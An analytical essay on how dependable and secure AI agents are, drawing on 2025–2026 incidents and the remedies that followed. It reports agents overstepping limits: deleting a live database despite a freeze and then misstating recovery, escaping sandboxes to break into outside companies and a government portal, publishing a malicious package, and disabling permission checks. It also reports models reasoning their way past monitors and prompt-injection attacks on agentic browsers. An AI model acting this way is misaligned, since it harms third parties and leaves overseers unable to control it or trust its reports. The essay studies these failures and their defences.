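Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent completes, which is a poor measure of whether anyone can depend on it. Two agents may both complete 70 per cent of tasks. One always succeeds at the same tasks, so its user can learn which ones not to give it. The other has a 70 per cent chance of completing any task each time it tries, so it completes a given task five times in a row only 17 per cent of the time, and its user can't predict which runs will fail.

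Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues proposed twelve measures to capture such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They fall into four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails or the user words the request differently.
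- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is whether it keeps to its constraints, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The researchers tested 14 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that organisations would demand reliability before trusting AI with important work, and this result suggests why they might have to wait. But the paper came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that summer and autumn, and two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

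A later example shows the same gap between ability and judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on hard scientific problems. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant. An agent working without an expert to catch such errors would build on them.

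### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days building an application with a coding agent made by the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

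This was partly a flaw in the product, because Replit let the agent work on the live database while it was still developing the application, which experienced programmers avoid. The agent also showed poor judgement when it ignored the freeze, and its false statement about recovery was a mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them.

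These repairs took little away from users and made the accident much harder to repeat, so the flaw in the product was temporary. But they did not make the model better at obeying an instruction to stop.

### OpenAI's agents in other people's systems

A year later, OpenAI's models did something much harder during a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), they escaped by exploiting a vulnerability that OpenAI had not known about. They correctly inferred that the answers were on Hugging Face's site. They broke into the company's systems to get them, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

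An unknown vulnerability in a sandbox is an ordinary bug, and OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. But to cheat, the models took a route that nobody had offered them. Supervision was also poor. Mowshowitz says in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the escaped model was loose for more than a week before OpenAI noticed.

After this incident OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing, and in mid-August it discovered a case from June 18 that had nothing to do with hacking exercises. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua reports in *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних* that an agent was collecting information on Australian government spending on medicines. It visited four Australian government sites and used three of them normally. When the fourth, a portal for Medicare statistics, did not provide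 what the agent requested, the agent looked for a way around the restriction and reached files that were not public. OpenAI says these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no sign of access to patients' records.

The agent was doing an ordinary research task and kept going after an ordinary refusal. The portal had a security weakness, but this time nobody had misconfigured a sandbox or asked the agent to attack anything. That makes the incident better evidence for the critics of autonomy than the more dramatic break-in at Hugging Face.

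OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says the company later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Earlier notice would help the next victim respond, but it would not make an agent accept a refusal.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

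OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, with a much longer analysis. All four happened in security exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

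In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its practice target, a fictional company, then found a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded users' records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the site was real but treated it as part of the exercise.

Anthropic then reran the model from key moments in this incident, changing one piece of evidence at a time. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost the same, at 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and most of those actions were harmless reading. A firm prohibition from the person running the exercise reduced it to zero. The model lacked a clear statement of its limits, which people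 can supply without retraining it.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior was more worrying. It published a malicious package on the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

Anthropic doubts that this reasoning was an honest reading of the evidence. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in reruns of the incident, Mythos 5 interpreted only 1 per cent of its tool results as signs of a real system. Separate copies of the same model, shown those results without the preceding task, classified 79 per cent as real. Pursuing the task had apparently changed how the model interpreted the results. Stronger hints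 that the system was real hardly affected its actions, although it stopped every time the researchers told it outright that it was affecting the real internet.

An unreleased research model also wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet. It broke into an outside system, came across the name of a real company, and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model backed off in only about 5.5 per cent of the reruns.

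In the newly disclosed case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried seven more times, then explored further and broke into a stranger's machine.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' judgement was also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four break-ins. Mowshowitz objects that a model fails as soon as it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not anything stops it.

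Both can be right, because they answer different questions. Isolation would have protected the victims, so it matters when deciding how to run the next test. But it would also have hidden the models' behaviour, which customers need to know about if their agents must use the internet to be useful. Open connections left by accident can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

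### What Anthropic changed

The company fixed the tests first. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier now blocks any attempt to probe or leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed and the exercise solvable, since an agent given an impossible task often looks for a solution elsewhere. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims ("you do not have internet access"), because a claim that turns out to be false gives the model a reason to doubt that anything it sees is real.

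Anthropic also checked whether existing safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely. Its filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all of them, but testers switch those filters off because the exercises consist of cyberattacks. Auto mode would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, which would probably have stopped both. It would have denied only 7 per cent of the research model's actions.

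Another safeguard is a language model that monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour by reviewing records afterwards. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. The monitor had also accepted the argument that the internet was simulated. Nobody had designed that argument as an attack, but it affected the monitor much as planted text might.

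### Smaller liberties on ordinary tasks

Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, many from tasks unrelated to security. The company judged that these cases had minimal effect on the world.

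Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. The article also reports that Mythos 5 twice obtained public records without paying the usual fee, once while working for an Anthropic researcher, and that several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic had imposed that limit partly to guard against prompt injection.

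Not all of the cases were overreach. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another test, the same model had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip from an invented witness. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police department's spam filter caught the tip, and Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months later.

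Afterwards Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders from the company's tests, but customers who want an agent to book travel or look up prices can't do the same.

These reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such cases occur. Anthropic has published one rate from real work inside the company. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases it started helper agents with permission checks disabled. Monitoring caught these actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's outputs, and all of them were aimed at finishing the user's task. If each task took 100 outputs and the actions were spread evenly, fewer than one task in a hundred would include one. That rate is low enough for an office assistant with limited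 access, but a company that runs a million such tasks a year could still see thousands of cases. The rate also leaves out any actions the monitors missed.

### Results from deliberately tempting tests

Anthropic tests whether newer models behave better by putting them in situations that invite overreach. In September it reported on simulated versions of the summer's incidents. One was a security exercise with no permitted solution, in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Another set used everyday coding and data work that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. For the 5.2 models, released in November, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could not be solved from inside it. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

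The table gives the percentage of runs or scenarios in which each model did what it should not have done.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to cross the boundary in coding work | Use of what lay outside the weakened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | not reported |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 39 |
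| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | not reported |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 21 |
| Opus 5.5 | not reported | not reported | 3.3 |
| Mythos 5.2 | not reported | not reported | 3.1 |

The rate of overreach fell from 39 per cent for Mythos 5 to 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 in only a few months. The models also became more capable over that period, which counts against the idea that overreach must rise with ability. Most of the scenarios had no legitimate solution, so Mythos 5.2 must have accepted failure in nearly all of those.

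However, comparisons with Mythos 5 make later improvement look larger, because it was the worst of the eight models in the security exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better there than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Models had become worse before they improved again. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview took overeager actions less often than any earlier model. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored worse on biased reasoning, averaging about 4 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 2.4 for Mythos Preview.

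Mythos 5.1's results also depended heavily on the test. It never tried to cross the boundary in the coding work, but it used what lay outside the weakened sandbox in about one scenario in five. A company that had seen only the coding result might have concluded that the problem was solved. Before the model's release, an outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw in a real sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

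### When a model suspects a test

A test predicts real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already telling its testers it thought they were testing it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

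Models don't always write down such suspicions, so Anthropic also looks for them in a model's internal states. An investigating system examines each test record, and another model scores how strongly signs of suspicion are connected to a choice the tested model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in a general audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, 43 per cent of records scored high enough that suspicion appears to have shaped a choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic published little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

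The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement this could explain. Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, and never escaped in those. Its escape rate in the other 57 per cent would then be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4 per cent. The same calculation for Mythos 5.1, assuming it suspected a test in 35 per cent of scenarios, gives about 32 per cent. On these assumptions, the newer model still improved about sixfold. However, the models may have suspected a test in more of the sandbox scenarios than assumed here, and internal signs may miss some of that suspicion.

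A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can also make its behaviour worse. In the security exercise, the newer models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this, because many of its training tasks take place on imitation websites where a model can't hurt anyone. A model that has learned to treat dubious situations as harmless may do more damage in a test than in real use, if it recognises real use as real. Mythos 5, however, mistook the real internet for a simulation and did damage there.

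The test results could therefore overstate or understate how dependable agents are in real use. Under Anthropic's guidelines, its models should behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Researchers could check whether they do by varying how obviously artificial a scenario is and comparing the results, as they did with individual pieces of evidence when they reran the incidents disclosed in July.

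### Whether training removes overreach or relocates it

Optimists can also point to faulty reinforcement learning tasks as a cause. A model can pass these tasks only by cheating, or can pass them more easily that way. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 such tasks, then put it in a simplified simulation of the break-in at Hugging Face. It carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the company's eight ordinary models did so. If faulty tasks teach overreach, engineers can find and repair them. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training tasks for various faults and reinstated them only after fixing them.

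Developers can also train restraint directly. Anthropic makes a normal task impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. In one experiment, two copies of a partly trained Mythos 5, both with an average biased-reasoning score of 5.2, continued training on different mixtures of tasks. The score fell to about 2.8 in the copy that trained on more of these impossible tasks, and to 4.1 in the copy that Anthropic released.

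The history of that release also supports the critics. Although Anthropic took overreach seriously, it chose the less restrained of two versions of Mythos 5 because people liked working with it. It had trained one version with some early exercises in restraint and the other without them, and in training the second it had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. It had feared that they made the model lazy but now doubts this, so including them may have made the model only slightly less useful, or no less useful at all.

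Critics of autonomy expect this to recur. Customers pay for an agent that gets past obstacles, and developers reward it for doing so. No rule written in advance can list every obstacle an agent should respect. An error message may reflect a deliberate restriction or just a fault, and an agent that gave up at every one would be useless. On this view, training removes the forms of overreach that developers have noticed, but the same persistence leads to others. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its older tests, in which models blackmailed fictional executives. In the same article, its researchers describe agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled transcripts or coached a person acting on their behalf.

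Whether the optimists or the critics are right depends on whether training teaches models a general habit of stopping at boundaries or only to avoid particular acts. A general habit should extend to boundaries no developer has thought of, whereas models that learn only to avoid particular acts will keep committing new offences in new situations. There is some evidence for the general habit. Biased reasoning had been declining across Anthropic's models before the company tracked it closely, so nobody had trained specifically against that measure. But the setback with Mythos 5, and the gap between 0 and 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, suggest that models still don't apply the habit consistently.

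A falling failure rate reduces risk more when nobody is attacking the agent than it does for prompt injection. An attacker looks for the one email in a thousand that works and sends it to everyone, whereas a rare lapse of judgement stays rare if nobody is trying to cause it. An agent that oversteps in one task out of 10,000 may well be safer than the employee it replaces, as long as each lapse does limited damage.

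This advantage shrinks when an agent can't complete its task legitimately. A persistent agent then tries one route after another until it finds a weak restriction, as an attacker would, and the most capable agents are the best at this search. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its practice target before it turned to the real company. Most of the serious cases of 2026 began with a refusal or a blocked path, so users can take an easy precaution while training improves. They can state the limits of a task and make it acceptable for the agent to return without a result. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, and a working command to quit might have prevented the break-in without any change to the model.

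## Whether known remedies are put to use

A user can state the limits of a task in one sentence, and withholding access to an account the agent doesn't need takes no work. These simple precautions could prevent much of the damage agents do, and stronger ones exist for people who will accept a slower or less capable agent. But the risk can last for years if people don't use these precautions.

### What people let agents reach

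In September 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published a survey of the access consumers give to AI agents. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36 per cent had given an agent access to their email, 33 per cent to their web browser, 31 per cent to messaging apps, 29 per cent to cloud storage, 23 per cent to health apps and 20 per cent to financial accounts. The article doesn't specify whether these are shares of all adults or only of people who use agents. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if agents look popular. Its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), appears under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing.

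Withholding a bank login protects less than it seems to if the agent can read the mailbox that receives the bank's password-reset messages.

People are more cautious about letting AI act on their money. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*, 16 per cent of respondents were interested in letting AI manage their money directly between July and September 2026, down from 20 per cent a year earlier. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, based the report on 31,447 responses to its own monthly surveys. The report also found that more people were connecting assistants to their bank and card accounts to get advice. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, also describes consumers as handing over control gradually.

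Some people adopt agents quickly even though they know the dangers. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a journalist who had covered cybersecurity for years wrote that she had been wary of giving agents her files and browser. Within a month, her agents were sorting her email and filling out her expense reports.

Many programmers let Claude Code act without asking them first. The agent does much of its work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule approving some of these commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, for example by letting the agent run any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five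 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

Among these programmers, permissions were clearly growing faster than the protection approval was meant to provide. The trend in the consumer surveys is less clear, since respondents became less willing to delegate money while access to accounts grew.

### How approval becomes a habit

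Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If three requests in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent.

Anthropic's experiment, in which most of the paid developers approved a plainly dangerous command, is better evidence. Their attention also declined as they worked. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The developers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, but this was true throughout the session, so it doesn't explain the decline.

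Users reject far more of an agent's requests when it asks less often and about more work at once. They turn down 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but they at least show that users read the plans. An agent that asked for approval once before starting might therefore get more real supervision than one that asked a hundred times. It would still need another check for anything that changed during the task.

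*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the leading models, recommends human confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions. But the forum also asks whether confirmation requests that people click through create an "illusion of oversight". Such an illusion could be worse than having no approval step if a company gives its agent more access because it believes someone is checking.

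### Letting software approve instead

In auto mode, now the default for most Claude Code customers, a classifier that is itself a language model approves or blocks any action that could do real harm. Anthropic restricts what it reads to the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly, and the agent can't persuade it that a bad action is acceptable. (Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled a monitor in exactly that way.)

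A quick filter checks each action first and blocks anything doubtful. The classifier then reconsiders the blocked actions more carefully and releases most of the harmless ones. If it refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user.

Anthropic has published several error rates, measured on different versions of the system.

| What the classifier judged | Error rate |
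|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the paid developers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The 17 per cent represents nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

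The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that developers had approved, while developers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could refuse, they would have blocked 89.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. Human review added almost nothing in this test, though Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems.

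Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 720 injection attacks on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the test is little evidence of how much the classifier helped. OpenAI's reviewer made more difference, since 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded without it.

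Auto mode has spread quickly because it saves effort. The payroll company Gusto adopted it to stop its engineers from bypassing checks they found tiresome. By contrast, a design such as CaMeL gives a firmer guarantee but leaves the agent unable to finish some tasks. But Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours, and the larger number of actions can cancel out the lower risk per action.

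### Comet, from patch to bypass

Patches from an agent's maker should be the easiest remedy to use, since users have to do little or nothing. On July 25, 2025, researchers at Brave told the AI search company Perplexity about a serious flaw in Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent. Brave makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent. If a user asked Comet to summarise a page, instructions hidden in the page could take over the agent. In Brave's demonstration, an attacker needed only a comment on the discussion site Reddit to take over the user's Perplexity account.

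Chaikin and Kaul Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

In October the same researchers found another vulnerability in Comet. When users asked about a screenshot, the browser followed instructions in it that were too faint for a person to notice. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, also describe a similar weakness in another company's browser and call the problem systemic. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited Comet, identified four injection techniques that could extract a user's private email.

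A later flaw got a more durable repair. On October 22, 2025, Zenity reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet's agent open files on the user's own computer and send their contents to an attacker. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, Perplexity acknowledged the report on December 4 and issued a fix on January 23, 2026. The fix stopped the agent from opening addresses that lead to local files, but four days later Zenity got around it by writing such an address in a different form. Perplexity released another patch on February 11. Zenity confirmed that it worked on February 13, 114 days after the original report.

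Ordinary code now blocks the agent from opening local files, regardless of what it has read, though the user can still open them. The first version of that code had a gap, but programmers could find and fix it as in any other software. The patch did not make the agent harder to deceive, so a planted invitation might still mislead it, and it could still act on websites where the user was logged in. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often, which helps only if users read the requests.

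Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said of this group of flaws, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." That describes the hijacking well. But the theft of local files had a remedy that had little downside for most users, and Perplexity could have included it from the start.

### Manus and the late warning

Manus is a general-purpose agent that works on a computer in the cloud. In June 2025, Johann Rehberger found that an instruction planted in a document could make Manus expose that computer to the internet and give an attacker the password. The only company contact he could find was the ordinary support address. When he published the flaw in *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* on his blog, Embrace The Red, he still didn't know what the company would fix.

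By 2026 Manus could detect planted instructions in an email and warn its user. The security firm Salt Labs tested this protection and noticed that Manus had begun to carry out the instructions before a safeguard interrupted it. The researchers then disguised the instructions in a rarely used form of code. TechRadar reports that Manus decoded and ran them, and warned the user only afterwards.

Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find vulnerabilities, and says the attack no longer works. This is a better process than writing to a support address. If the fix only made the safeguard detect one disguise, attackers can look for another, but if it stopped Manus from running code that arrives by email, it blocked that whole route of attack. Salt Labs advises companies to control what an agent does in every system it can reach, because inspecting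 prompts isn't enough.

### Why sellers and buyers leave gaps

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why markets for used cars can fill up with bad ones. Buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for it, so the owners of good cars stop selling. The market for agents has a similar problem. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether an agent handles email well, but not whether it would resist a skilled attacker, and even specialists' benchmarks disagree. A company therefore gains more customers by adding a function than by preventing an attack that customers will never see.

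The market also rewards speed. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times the previous year's total. In November 2025 Willison pointed out that Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a "known issue" in Antigravity, its new coding tool. Researchers could not claim a reward for reporting it, because Google already knew about it and was working on a fix, but people were using the tool in the meantime.

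Responsibility is also divided. The Frontier Model Forum assigns parts of it to model developers, makers of tools and harnesses, companies that deploy agents, websites that agents visit, and users. Each controls something the others don't. But the forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants, which leaves a critical decision to the person who usually knows least about the danger.

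An agent can get around one company's safeguards by using another company's product. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an experiment in which Zenity got OpenAI's Atlas browser to put a tablet in the shopping cart of a logged-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did. OpenAI's safeguards worked as intended, but OpenAI had no control over Amazon's safeguards.

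A user's settings can also make a developer's mistake worse. Anthropic's Chrome extension didn't check whether a click came from a person, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's email. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm that found this flaw rated it high severity by default, and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Anthropic could fix the missing check, but users who turned on that setting had chosen to go without confirmation.

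Safeguards work badly when the party able to prevent a loss doesn't bear it. The security engineer Ross Anderson gave a well-known example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When American customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security.

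### Liability, insurance and regulators

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't determine who pays when an outsider hijacks an agent. American rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised bank transfers, but they generally don't protect someone who gave another person access to the account. It is unclear whether those rules treat an AI agent like that person.

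EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a directive that extends product liability to software, including defects that the maker could have fixed with a security update. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not privacy breaches or financial losses on their own, which are the most likely results of a hijacked email assistant.

Insurers can also require security measures. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many refused to cover companies that protected their accounts with only a password. With AI, some have started by limiting what they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead offers insurance for agents that pass its security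 tests. But insurers price risks from past claims, and few of those involve agents.

Governments can influence AI suppliers by setting conditions on what they buy. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it in decisions with serious effects on people, and to keep humans overseeing it. A similar requirement that agents resist prompt injection would give suppliers a direct reason to invest in defences. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk work, but this advice is not binding.

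The break-ins and other incidents of 2026 have drawn in regulators with stronger powers. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wants documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include promising more safety than a company delivers.

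The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed. Since August, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' internal tests outside its authority. Both inquiries concern the largest developers and wouldn't directly affect a small business that gives its agent too much access.

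### Whether losses will bring investment

Optimists can reply that security investment has usually followed losses, as it did with Windows worms and SQL injection. Payment cards show how quickly that investment can come once those who can prevent the losses have to pay for them. Banks in other countries had been replacing magnetic stripes with chips for years when thieves stole the details of about 40 million cards from the American retailer Target in 2013. From October 2015, American card networks made the bank or shop that had not adopted chips pay for most counterfeit fraud. By 2018, Visa was reporting that such fraud had fallen by about three quarters at shops that had upgraded.

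In some respects, the makers of agents have reacted sooner than the older industries did. OpenAI launched Atlas only two months after Brave disclosed the first Comet flaw, and had already adopted several of Brave's recommendations, according to Kaul Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*. Zenity later found Atlas the best protected of the AI browsers it tested, though Zenity still broke into it. Researchers rather than criminals discovered the flaws in Comet and Manus, so the companies could fix them without waiting for customers to lose money. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve their agents, since people who are reluctant to let AI manage their money won't buy that service.

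But card fraud appears on a statement, and the victim can complain to a bank that can trace the payment. A person whose agent leaks an email may never find out, and even a victim who does may not know which of five parties to blame. The card networks also had a remedy ready to impose, while the makers of general-purpose agents have to choose between classifiers that sometimes fail and strict designs that stop agents from completing some tasks. If agents follow the older pattern, protection should improve first for payments and company databases, where losses are obvious and the victims have lawyers, and probably last for private messages and for people who never chose to use an agent.
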